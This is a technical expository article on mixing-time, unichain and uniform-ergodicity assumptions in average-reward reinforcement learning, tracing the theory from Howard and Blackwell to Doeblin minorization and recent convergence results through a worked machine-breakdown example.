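# Mixing-time and uniform ergodicity assumptions in average-reward and policy-gradient reinforcement learning

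## Long-run averages, mixing times and a machine that can break

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, usually a program, can learn good behaviour from the rewards that follow its actions. Much of its theory consists of proofs that an algorithm, after a stated number of steps, arrives at behaviour close to the best possible. When the goal is a high average reward over an unlimited future, these proofs usually assume that, whatever rule the agent follows in its environment, the influence of its starting point dies out at a bounded rate. Such conditions have names like "mixing-time assumption" and "uniform ergodicity". They matter for average-reward algorithms, which aim at the long-run average directly, and for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a rule for choosing actions in small steps in the direction that raises its reward. Some of these conditions are mild, but others rule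 out, by definition, any environment in which a mistake can do lasting damage. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Policies and the chains they induce

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. The version in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$, not on how the agent reached $s$.

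A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it fixes the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action. (A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state.) Once the policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the picture, and what remains is a Markov chain, a process that hops from state to state with probabilities

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

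Fixing a policy in a decision process produces a Markov chain, called the policy's induced chain. Each policy has its own chain, and much of the difficulty with mixing assumptions comes from which of these chains they cover.

Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if the chain is certain to return to it after leaving, and transient if it might never return. Recurrent states are grouped into recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. A finite chain has at least one recurrent class, and every run ends up in one and stays there, possibly after passing through transient states.

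A stationary distribution is a distribution $\mu$ over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged, $\mu = \mu P_\pi$. If the chain has only one recurrent class, it has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. This share is zero for transient states. If there are several recurrent classes, each has its own stationary distribution, and the long-run shares depend on which class the chain enters.

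An endless stream of rewards usually has an infinite sum, so the theory needs some other way to score a policy. One is the discounted return, which weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$v_\gamma(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Dewanto and Gallagher recall that the discounted return exactly equals the expected undiscounted total reward of a process that has probability $1-\gamma$ of ending permanently at each step, whatever the agent does. They add that this interpretation may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, as it does for a machine that breaks sooner under rough treatment.

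The other score is the gain, the long-run average reward per step:

$$g(\pi, s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

With a single recurrent class, the gain is the average of the rewards weighted by the stationary distribution, and it is the same from every starting state. With several classes, the gain can depend on the starting state. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) order the states so that each recurrent class has its own block on the diagonal of the transition matrix, and the last rows hold the probabilities of moving from transient states into each class. The gain from a transient state is the average of the classes' gains, weighted by the probability of ending in each class. If a run from that state ends in a class of gain 0.8 with probability 0.3, and otherwise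 in a class of gain 0, the state's gain is 0.24, although the long-run average reward of each run is either 0.8 or 0.

### How long a chain takes to settle

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions over states are. For $\mu$ and $\nu$ it is $\tfrac12 \sum_s |\mu(s) - \nu(s)|$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ of a chain is the smallest number of steps after which the state distribution is within 1/4 of the stationary distribution, from every starting state. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, omit the factor of ½ and require the sum to be at most 1/2, which is equivalent. The 1/4 threshold is a convention, and it is convenient because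 the distance is at most $2^{-k}$ after $k$ mixing times.

A chain with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Let a machine be either working or broken. In each step a working machine breaks with probability $a$, and a broken one returns to work with probability $b$. If $w_t$ is the probability that the machine works at step $t$, then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + b\,(1-w_t) = b + (1-a-b)\,w_t.$$

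The fixed point of this equation is $w^* = b/(a+b)$, the stationary share of working time. Subtracting it from both sides gives $w_{t+1} - w^* = (1-a-b)(w_t - w^*)$. The gap shrinks by the same factor at every step, and because there are only two states, its absolute value is the total variation distance to the stationary distribution.

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the stationary probability of working is 0.6, and the gap to it halves at each step. A machine that starts in working order is working after one, two and three steps with probability 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. For one that starts broken, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The broken start is farther from the stationary distribution, at distances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 after zero, one and two steps, so the mixing time is 2.

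If $a = b = 1$, the factor is $-1$. The machine alternates between the two states forever, so it works exactly half the time, but its distribution at step $t$ never converges. Chains that cycle like this are called periodic and have no finite mixing time. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, consider excluding them a minor restriction, since one action with some chance of staying in the same state typically makes the chain aperiodic.

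### Classes of decision process

A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other. A decision process is irreducible if every policy's chain is irreducible. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a process recurrent.

The unichain condition is weaker. It requires every policy to have exactly one recurrent class but allows transient states. Each policy then has one stationary distribution and one gain, whatever the starting state. Some definitions consider only deterministic policies and others include randomised ones, but they are equivalent. If a randomised policy had two recurrent classes, choosing one of its actions in each state would give a deterministic policy under which both classes remained closed, so that policy would also have at least two recurrent classes.

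In a weakly communicating process, the agent can get between any two states in a main group under some policy, which may differ from pair to pair, and all remaining states are transient under every policy. If there are no remaining states, the process is communicating. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the two notions to Bather (1973) and Platzman (1977). The weaker condition is enough to make the best achievable gain the same from every starting state, a property that *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses. This holds because the agent can steer from anywhere in the main group to the best recurrent class and stay there. Zurek and colleagues point out that the gains of suboptimal policies may still vary with the starting state.

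A process is multichain if at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes, so that the policy's gain can depend on the starting state. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the literature also uses the word loosely, for any decision process, and Lee and Ryu do so explicitly. In the strict sense, a process can be both multichain and weakly communicating. Suppose a machine never breaks under careful use, and once it is broken its operator can either order a repair, which takes one step, or leave it broken. The policy "use carefully, never repair" has two recurrent classes, working and broken, so the process is multichain. If careful use earns 0.8 a step, the gains of these classes are 0.8 and 0. But the process is also weakly communicating, because the operator can get from either state to the other, and so the best gain does not depend on where the machine starts.

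*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) shows how restrictive the unichain condition is in deterministic processes, where each action leads to one definite next state. In these processes, the condition means that every two loops must share a state, because otherwise a single policy could follow either loop forever, depending on where it starts. Connecting two unichain processes with a transition in each direction generally produces a process that is not unichain, even though the agent can move between the two parts at will. Every irreducible process is unichain and every unichain process is weakly communicating, but neither converse holds.

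### Three versions of one machine

The following small decision process shows why these distinctions matter. While a machine is working, its operator chooses at each step between careful use, which earns 0.8 and breaks the machine with probability $c$, and fast use, which earns 1 and breaks it with probability $p = 0.01$. While the machine is broken, it earns 0, the operator has no choice to make, and it starts working again with probability $q$ at each step. The three cases differ only in $c$ and $q$.

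| | Case A: repairable | Case B: certain, permanent breakdown | Case C: avoidable, permanent breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ (breakdown, careful) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| $q$ (repair) | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain of careful use | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 if working at the start, 0 if broken |
| Gain of fast use | about 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing time, careful | 3,466 steps | 13,863 steps | none |
| Mixing time, fast | 136 steps | 138 steps | 138 steps |
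| Class | irreducible | unichain, not irreducible | multichain, not weakly communicating |

All the entries follow from the two-state formulas. In case A, careful use has $a = b = 0.0001$, so the machine works half the time and the gain is half of 0.8. Fast use breaks the machine a hundred times as often but doesn't speed up repair, so the working share drops to 0.0001/0.0101, just under 1%. Under both policies, and all policies in between, the machine can go from working to broken and back, so the process is irreducible. A short mixing time does not imply a good policy. The fast policy mixes in 136 steps, about 25 times sooner than the careful one, but in the long run it leaves the machine broken about 99% of the time.

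In case B, a broken machine cannot be repaired. The broken state is a trap, a set of low-reward states that no action can leave. Careful use only delays the average breakdown from 100 steps to 10,000, so under every policy the working state is transient and the broken state is the only recurrent class. This makes the process unichain. It is also weakly communicating, with the broken state as its main group, which shows that a weakly communicating process can contain irreversible mistakes. Every policy has gain 0.

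Case C has the same trap, but careful use now avoids it entirely. Under careful use a working machine works forever and a broken one stays broken, so there are two recurrent classes and the process is multichain. Fast use has only one recurrent class. The process is not weakly communicating, because the operator cannot get from broken to working, and working is not transient under every policy. Even the best gain depends on the starting state. The gain is also discontinuous in the policy. If the operator uses a working machine fast with probability $x$ at each step, it eventually breaks for any $x > 0$, and the gain is 0. At $x = 0$ the gain is 0.8. Lee and Ryu cite a 1968 counterexample by Schweitzer for this kind of discontinuity, and prove that it can occur only at the edge of the set of policies, where some action has probability zero.

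### What papers mean by "ergodic"

Many papers state their condition simply as "ergodic", but they define the word differently. In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) use it to mean that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic, as does *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026). *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) follows a classification by Kallenberg (2002) in which "ergodic" means "recurrent" and periodic chains are allowed, so an ergodic process need not have a finite mixing time. Lee and Ryu require a single recurrent class and aperiodicity. Taken literally, this definition includes case B, but Lee and Ryu also state that the stationary distribution is positive in every state, which holds only if no state is transient.

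Work on exploration often uses "ergodic" in a much weaker sense. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a process ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other under *some* policy, a property also known as communicating. The machine with the optional repair is ergodic by this definition but not by Arda and Eryilmaz's. Moldovan and Abbeel describe the condition informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and they object that most physical systems do not satisfy even this. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own. Case A meets their definition, but cases B and C do not.

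Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" to describe rewards instead of states. They call a reward process ergodic if the average along one infinitely long run equals the average over infinitely many runs at a single step. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. A safe route takes 20 steps. A direct route takes 10 but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that someone permanently destroys the robot. The expected reward for the next trip is about 89 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one, but a robot that always takes the direct route is almost sure to be destroyed eventually. This is case C with routes in place of speeds.

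They count unrecoverable states among the things that break ergodicity, but they define ergodicity in two ways. The strict definition requires the two averages to agree at every step. Case B fails it, because at any given step a few machines out of infinitely many are still earning, while the average along each single run is 0. The asymptotic definition requires agreement only in the limit, and they prove that a unichain and aperiodic chain satisfies it. Case B and the robot that always takes the direct route are both unichain and aperiodic, so their rewards are ergodic in the asymptotic sense, and in the long run those rewards are all zero.

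### Why the speed has to appear in the guarantee

A chain's class determines where it ends up but not how quickly, and the speed matters to an algorithm that runs for finitely many steps. In case A, over the first 10 steps from working order, fast use earns about 0.96 a step on average and careful use about 0.80, the reverse of their ranking by gain. The average under careful use then takes about 200,000 steps to come within 0.01 of its limit of 0.4. A learner that uses the machine carefully for 1,000 steps sees no breakdown with probability about 0.9, and its data are then identical to the data from case C, where careful use has a gain of 0.8. No analysis can distinguish the two machines from those data, so any bound on the error after a given number of steps must contain some quantity that differs between them. Arda and Eryilmaz describe the same difficulty in proofs, where cutting off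 an infinite-horizon average at a finite horizon introduces a bias that only mixing keeps under control. Discounting has a built-in horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the discounted return times $1-\gamma$ tends to the gain as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But error bounds for discounted problems typically grow with a power of that horizon, and for any power above the first, the bound times $1-\gamma$ goes to infinity in the limit. Average-reward proofs therefore include the speed of convergence explicitly. They may use the mixing time, the ε-return mixing time of the E3 algorithm (the number of steps after which a policy's average return stays within ε of its gain), or a Doeblin minorization, which guarantees from every state a fixed minimum probability of moving according to one common distribution.

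## 1960 to 1996: the average-reward criterion and the finite losses it ignores

### Howard, Blackwell and the long run

The average-reward problem grew out of a mail-order business. Howard (2002) recalls studying how the American retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company could best mail out its catalogues. His model predicted a rise in profitability of a few percent, worth several million dollars a year, and a trial on closely monitored customers confirmed it. He had found the best policy by value iteration, which works backwards one period at a time, but suspected that there was a more direct method. After about six months of work, he developed policy iteration. Sears kept the catalogue work confidential, so his book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960) explains the method with a toymaker and a taxi driver.

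Policy iteration alternates two steps. Value determination takes the current policy $\pi$ and solves for its gain $g$ and a relative value $h(s)$ for each state:

$$g + h(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, h(s').$$

Adding a constant to every $h(s)$ changes nothing, so one of the values can be set to 0. Policy improvement then picks, in each state, the action with the largest $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')$, and the method stops when no action changes. (This is the version for policies with one recurrent class. With several classes, the improvement step has to compare gains first.)

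In Case B, where the machine eventually breaks for good under every policy, the method takes two rounds, starting from fast use. The broken machine earns nothing forever, so $g = 0$, and with $h(\text{broken}) = 0$ the equation for the working state is $h = 1 + 0.99h$, which gives $h = 100$. In the improvement step, fast use scores 100 and careful use scores $0.8 + 0.9999 \times 100 = 100.79$, so the method switches to careful use. The relative value of the working state is then 8,000. Fast use scores only $1 + 0.99 \times 8{,}000 = 7{,}921$, so the method stops. It has found the sensible policy, although both policies have a gain of 0.

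Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) treated the same problem as the limit of the discounted problem as the discount factor rises to 1. Blackwell considered the discounted problem solved by Howard but called the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult". He thought his method was simpler than Howard's, though he described his results as still incomplete. Lee and Ryu credit Howard with introducing the average-reward setup and Blackwell with its theoretical framework.

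### Why a finite loss leaves the gain unchanged

If two streams of rewards between 0 and 1 differ only in their first $N$ steps, their totals over $T$ steps differ by at most $N$. Their averages then differ by at most $N/T$, which goes to 0 as $T$ grows, so the two long-run averages are equal.

The same holds when $N$ is random, as the time of a breakdown is. The expected averages then differ by at most

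$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(N,T)]}{T}.$$

The ratio $\min(N,T)/T$ never exceeds 1, and it goes to 0 in every run where $N$ is finite. If $N$ is finite with probability 1, the ratio's expectation therefore goes to 0 by dominated convergence, so the loss has no effect on the gain even if its expected duration is infinite.

In case B, let $N$ be the step by which two machines, one used carefully and one used fast, have both broken. Both earn 0 after step $N$, so the two policies have the same gain. But before breaking, the carefully used machine earns about 8,000 in total on average (0.8 a step for 10,000 steps), while the one used fast earns about 100.

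Regret, the usual score for a learning algorithm, inherits the problem. It compares what the algorithm earned with what the best gain $g^*$ would have brought in over the same time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t.$$

In case B, $g^* = 0$ and no reward is negative, so the regret is never positive. If the machine breaks on the first step of fast use, for example, the regret stays at $-1$. Every algorithm therefore satisfies a regret bound of a constant times $\sqrt{T}$, even one that learns nothing. If regret were measured against the largest expected total reward that any policy can collect in $T$ steps, instead of $Tg^*$, the expected regret of fast use would approach 7,900 as $T$ grows.

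The argument above does not apply when the trap is avoidable. In case C, careful use never breaks the machine, so the loss from breaking it never ends and lowers the gain. The gain does not reflect damage that every policy eventually does or damage that can be repaired.

### The same machine under discounting

With a discount factor $\gamma$, a working machine that earns $r$ a step and breaks for good with probability $b$ has the value $v = r + \gamma(1-b)v$, so

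$$v_\gamma = \frac{r}{1 - \gamma(1-b)}.$$

The table gives this value for both ways of using the machine in case B, together with the value times $1-\gamma$, which tends to the gain.

| $\gamma$ | Careful, $v_\gamma$ | Fast, $v_\gamma$ | Careful, $(1-\gamma)v_\gamma$ | Fast, $(1-\gamma)v_\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.99 | 9.17 | 0.799 | 0.917 |
| 0.99 | 79.2 | 50.3 | 0.792 | 0.503 |
| 0.9999 | 4,000 | 99.0 | 0.400 | 0.0099 |
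| 0.999999 | 7,921 | 99.99 | 0.0079 | 0.0001 |

Fast use has the higher discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$, because the effective horizon of 10 steps is too short for many breakdowns, but careful use has the higher value at $\gamma = 0.99$. The two values are equal at $\gamma = 0.2/0.2079 \approx 0.962$, a horizon of about 26 steps. Discounting takes early rewards into account, but the ranking depends on the choice of $\gamma$, and each policy is optimal for some $\gamma$.

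As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted values in the table tend to the totals of 8,000 and 100. The gain is the limit of the discounted value after it is multiplied by $1-\gamma$. That multiplication shrinks both values to 0, which removes the difference between them.

### Bias, n-discount and Blackwell optimality

For a fixed policy in a finite process, the discounted value splits into parts of different size as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

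$$v_\gamma(\pi,s) = \frac{g(\pi,s)}{1-\gamma} + h(\pi,s) + e_\gamma(\pi,s), \qquad e_\gamma \to 0.$$

The first part grows without limit unless the gain is 0. The second, $h$, is the bias, the total reward the policy collects above or below the gain before it settles. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the best gain from every state and, among the policies with that gain, the largest bias. In case B every policy has the best gain, so the choice depends on bias, which favours careful use: its bias from the working state is 8,000, compared with 100 for the alternative.

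Arthur Veinott, an operations researcher, turned this into a ladder of criteria. A policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal if, for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$,

$$\liminf_{\gamma \to 1}\, (1-\gamma)^{-n}\big[v_\gamma(\pi^*,s) - v_\gamma(\pi,s)\big] \ge 0.$$

For $n=-1$ the bracket is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and the condition is gain optimality. For $n=0$ the condition is bias optimality. For larger $n$ the bracket is divided by a power of $1-\gamma$, so differences that vanish as $\gamma$ approaches 1 also matter. Jonsson (2017) notes that Blackwell called the $n=0$ criterion "near optimality", that Lippman renamed it "1-optimality" in 1969, and that recent authors use "0-discount optimality" and "bias optimality".

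Changing case B slightly shows what the criteria stricter than bias optimality add. If careful use breaks the machine with probability 0.008 instead of 0.0001, both policies collect 100 in total on average, careful use over 125 steps and fast use over 100, so both are bias-optimal. Fast use collects the money sooner, so its discounted value is higher, by about $2{,}500(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. This difference goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but dividing it by $1-\gamma$ leaves about 2,500, so fast use is the better policy under the criterion with $n=1$.

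Blackwell optimality is the strongest criterion in this hierarchy. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) restates the known result that this is equivalent to being $n$-discount optimal for every $n$. A finite process always has such a policy, because the discounted value of a state under a deterministic policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two such ratios are either identical or cross finitely often, and there are finitely many policies and states to compare, so there is a last crossing. A policy that is optimal just above it stays optimal up to 1. In the original case B the last crossing is at 0.962, and careful use is Blackwell-optimal.

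Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, gave a linear-programming procedure that finds optimal policies over the entire range of discount factors. For case B, the optimal policy is fast use below 0.962 and careful use above. But Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call the existing algorithms for Blackwell-optimal policies very complicated. These algorithms use either linear programs whose numbers are power series or a sequence of nested optimality equations that goes back to Veinott. Grand-Clément and Petrik instead aim to solve one ordinary discounted problem, with a discount factor so close to 1 that its solution must be Blackwell-optimal.

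All these criteria share some omissions. The gain comes first on every rung, so a policy that gives up 8,000 at the start for an extra 0.000001 a step is preferred, although it needs eight billion steps to recover the loss. They also rank rules that somebody follows from the beginning, and do not count what a learner destroys while it is finding the rule. Once the machine in case B has broken, every policy has gain 0, bias 0 and discounted value 0 from the state it is in. An operator who broke it by experimenting is, from that moment, Blackwell-optimal whatever he does. (The E3 algorithm of 1998 has the same difficulty under discounting, and promises a good policy only from the state in which it halts.)

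### Learning the finer criteria

In the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers took up the average-reward criterion, developing algorithms to maximize the gain. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) reviewed these algorithms and tested one, R-learning, in detail. R-learning was quite sensitive to its exploration strategy and could settle into suboptimal cycles, but with careful tuning it outperformed Q-learning, the standard discounted method, in both test domains. Kaelbling (1996) reports Mahadevan's further finding that the existing learning algorithms for average reward, and some dynamic-programming ones, do not always produce bias-optimal policies. Kaelbling judged the relative merits of the discounted and bias-optimal models to be "still under debate".

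His objection to the gain was the reverse of case B. If several policies all reach an absorbing goal, a state that ends the task, they have the same gain however much reward each loses on the way. In *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* (1996), Mahadevan therefore proposed a method that learns a model of the environment and computes a bias-optimal policy from it. On a problem of admitting customers to a queue, it used the queue much more efficiently than a gain-optimal method did, but it has to solve at least two nested optimality equations.

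*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example of why one equation may not be enough. It has two positions, left and right. Staying on the left earns 2 a step, and moving from left to right earns 0. Moving from right to left earns 3, and staying on the right earns $2+\theta$, where $\theta$ is a small unknown number. If $\theta = 0$, "go left and stay" and "go right and stay" both have gain 2. Compared with earning 2 every step, moving right loses 2 once and moving left adds 1 once, so "go left and stay" is the only bias-optimal policy. But policy iteration that starts from "go right and stay" stops there. That policy's relative values are $-2$ on the left and 0 on the right, so staying on the left scores the same as moving right, and the usual rule keeps the current action in a tie. A further equation is needed to break the tie.

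The trouble is worse for a learner, because it has only estimates. If $\theta$ is positive, however small, going right has the higher gain and is the unique best policy. No finite amount of data can establish that $\theta$ is exactly 0, and a learner that acts on its estimates will switch between the two policies indefinitely.

Boone and Tuynman solve half of this problem. Their algorithm, HOPE, tries actions uniformly at random, estimates a model, and runs a version of policy iteration on it that treats actions as tied if their scores differ by less than a tolerance of $t^{-1/4}$ at step $t$. Sampling errors shrink faster, roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, so HOPE eventually treats true ties as ties. The tolerance also eventually falls below any real difference, though it takes $10^8$ steps to fall to 0.01. Boone and Tuynman prove that for every optimality criterion in the hierarchy, the probability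 that HOPE recommends a wrong policy goes to 0.

Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop in finite time and certify its answer with a stated confidence if and only if exactly one policy is Bellman-optimal, meaning roughly that it solves the average-reward optimality equation. They also prove that this condition is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality.

They prove necessity by perturbing the environment. Given a Bellman-optimal policy with one recurrent class, they slightly lower the reward of every action it does not use. They then add a tiny chance, at every step, of jumping to any state, and adjust the rewards to compensate. The resulting environment can be arbitrarily close to the original, but the chosen policy is now the only gain-optimal one. If there are two Bellman-optimal policies, they can do the same for each, and no finite sample reliably distinguishes the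 two altered environments from the original.

Their result extends a 2023 result by Boone and Gaujal for processes with deterministic transitions. The guarantee of stopping can be weak in practice. In Case A, the repairable machine, careful use is the unique Bellman-optimal policy. But the stopping rule requires a margin of error of about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, because the machine takes 10,000 steps on average to break or to recover and the bias has a span of 4,000. Reaching that margin takes around $10^{15}$ samples of each state-action pair. The rule may be far from the best possible, and Boone and Tuynman leave the number of samples needed as an open question.

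The theorems also assume a communicating process, which excludes cases B and C. Boone and Tuynman explain that learners must explore everywhere and "should not be punished for ending up trapped in low-reward states". No version of HOPE could work in case B with a single machine, because the run contains exactly one breakdown, which is not enough to estimate two breakdown rates. So the existing guarantees for learning the finer criteria do not cover the environment in which the gain fails most completely.

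### The case for the plain average

These refinements matter little in Howard's taxi problem. In the version the University of Texas reproduces, a driver works three towns and can cruise for passengers, join the queue at a cab stand or, in two of the towns, wait for a radio call. The refinements matter little because the work has no natural last day, and a poor first morning matters less and less over the years.

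The bias measures how much less. In case A, under careful use, starting with a broken machine instead of a working one leads to a one-time expected loss of 4,000. Over a million steps, that averages 0.004 a step, or one percent of the gain of 0.4, and the percentage keeps falling as the number of steps grows. Arda and Eryilmaz mention scheduling, queueing and communication networks among the fields where the steady state is what matters. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* similarly argues, crediting Schwartz (1993), that when a task's best behaviour is a cycle repeated forever, maximising the average payoff is more natural than discounting and takes less computation.

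On such tasks, discounting can also favor a policy with a much lower gain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fast use beats careful use in case A by almost the same margin as in case B, because repair is too slow to matter within 10 steps. Fast use is then the discounted optimum, although its gain is about forty times lower. The average-reward criterion avoids this error and has no discount factor to set. A discount factor closer to 1 would also avoid it, but how close it must be depends on the breakdown rates, which the learner does not know.

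This defence holds when the agent can recover its early losses and keep earning afterwards. The weaker conditions on the environment guarantee neither. Case B is both unichain and weakly communicating, yet the agent earns all of its reward in a transient state, so the entire 8,000 counts as a start-up effect. This cannot happen if every policy's chain is irreducible, because the agent then keeps returning to every state, so a broken machine will work again.

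## How ergodicity conditions entered control theory, and which outcomes they rule out

Irreducibility is one of several conditions that control theory took from the study of Markov chains, which involve no decisions. The condition behind many bounds on mixing times goes back to Wolfgang Doeblin's work in Paris in the late 1930s. It is easy to check by hand on a small chain, and a short argument derives from it both a rate of mixing and a description of the environments that cannot satisfy it.

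### Doeblin's condition

A chain satisfies a one-step Doeblin minorization if there are a number $\alpha > 0$ and a distribution $\nu$ over states such that

$$P(s' \mid s) \ge \alpha\,\nu(s') \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

From every state, the chain then moves according to $\nu$ with probability at least $\alpha$. For example, the two-state machine breaks with probability 0.2 and returns to work with probability 0.3. Whatever its present state, at the next step it will be working with probability at least 0.3 and broken with probability at least 0.2. The condition therefore holds with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a $\nu$ that puts 0.6 on working and 0.4 on broken. The largest possible $\alpha$, called the chain's Doeblin coefficient, is always found by taking the smallest probability of moving to each next state, over all current states, and adding these up.

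To see why this makes the chain settle, split each move into two stages. First toss a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. On heads, draw the next state from $\nu$. On tails, draw it from

$$R(s' \mid s) = \frac{P(s' \mid s) - \alpha\,\nu(s')}{1-\alpha}.$$

The condition guarantees that these numbers are not negative, and they sum to 1. The two stages together reproduce the original chain because $\alpha\nu + (1-\alpha)R = P$.

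Now run two copies of the chain, one from any state $s$ and the other from the stationary distribution $\mu$. Both copies use the same coin, and on heads they also use the same draw from $\nu$. At the first head they land in the same state, and from then on they can make identical moves. They are still apart after $t$ steps only if all $t$ tosses came up tails, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^t$. The second copy has distribution $\mu$ at every step, and the two copies can assign different probabilities to an event only to the extent that they are apart. So, from every start,

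$$\|P^t(s,\cdot) - \mu\|_{TV} \le (1-\alpha)^t,$$

and the mixing time is at most $\ln 4/\alpha$, rounded up. Probabilists call this kind of argument a coupling. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, survey results of this type, proving many of them by coupling, and trace the bound to Doeblin, Joseph Doob and Markov himself.

The coupling also works if the transition probabilities change from step to step, as long as each step satisfies the inequality. Doeblin was interested in such chains from the start, as *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (2023) notes. An agent that revises its policy while it learns produces a chain of this kind. This is why a minorization that covers every action is so convenient in reinforcement learning:

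$$p(s' \mid s,a) \ge \alpha\,\nu(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a, s'.$$

It implies the inequality for every policy, randomised or not, and for every sequence of policies.

Many chains that mix quickly fail the one-step condition. Suppose a token moves around a circle of three positions, and at each step it stays where it is or moves one place clockwise, each with probability ½. For each position, there is another from which the token cannot reach it in one step, so $\alpha = 0$. After two steps, the token is in each position with probability at least ¼ wherever it started, so the two-step probabilities satisfy the condition with $\alpha = ¾$ and a uniform $\nu$. The general version replaces $P$ with its $m$-th power, $P^m(s' \mid s) \ge \alpha\,\nu(s')$. Applying the coupling to blocks of $m$ steps then gives the bound $(1-\alpha)^{\lfloor t/m \rfloor}$. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024),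 which is about prediction intervals for time series, uses the same splitting in a short proof.

A related condition, which *Ergodic Markov processes and Poisson equations (lecture notes)* (2016) credits to Markov, is older than Doeblin's. It requires only that the next-state distributions from any *two* states overlap, not that all states share one common part. The circle satisfies it in a single step, because any two positions share one possible destination. In a finite chain, the choice between these measures matters little. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning for Mixing Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2023) uses the "minorization time", the expected number of steps between heads in the coin construction, and proves it equivalent to the mixing time.

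### One bound for all starts, and one for all policies

Sean Meyn and Richard Tweedie's textbook *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* (1993) became the standard reference on convergence for general state spaces. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) cites it for the fact that Doeblin's condition is sufficient for uniform ergodicity. (Confusingly, these notes use "mixing time" for the number of steps $m$ in the condition.) Ortner (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, defines the property for a single chain. There must be a finite $L$ and a $\theta < 1$ such that

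$$\sup_{s}\, \|P^n(s,\cdot) - \mu\|_{TV} \le L\,\theta^n \quad \text{for all } n.$$

"Uniform" here means uniform over starting states. A finite chain is uniformly ergodic exactly when it has one recurrent class and is aperiodic. For an infinite chain, uniform ergodicity is a much stronger condition. For example, a queue of unlimited length that serves at most one customer per step needs at least n steps to empty from length n. It may converge to its stationary distribution from every starting length, but it is not uniformly ergodic because no single convergence rate holds for all of them.

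In a decision process, uniformity can also apply across policies. Ortner calls a process uniformly ergodic if every policy's chain is uniformly ergodic, and defines the mixing time of the process as the largest mixing time of any policy's chain. This maximum exists because he considers deterministic policies, and a finite process has only finitely many of them. Policy-gradient algorithms search over infinitely many randomised policies, whose mixing times may have no finite upper bound even if each one is finite.

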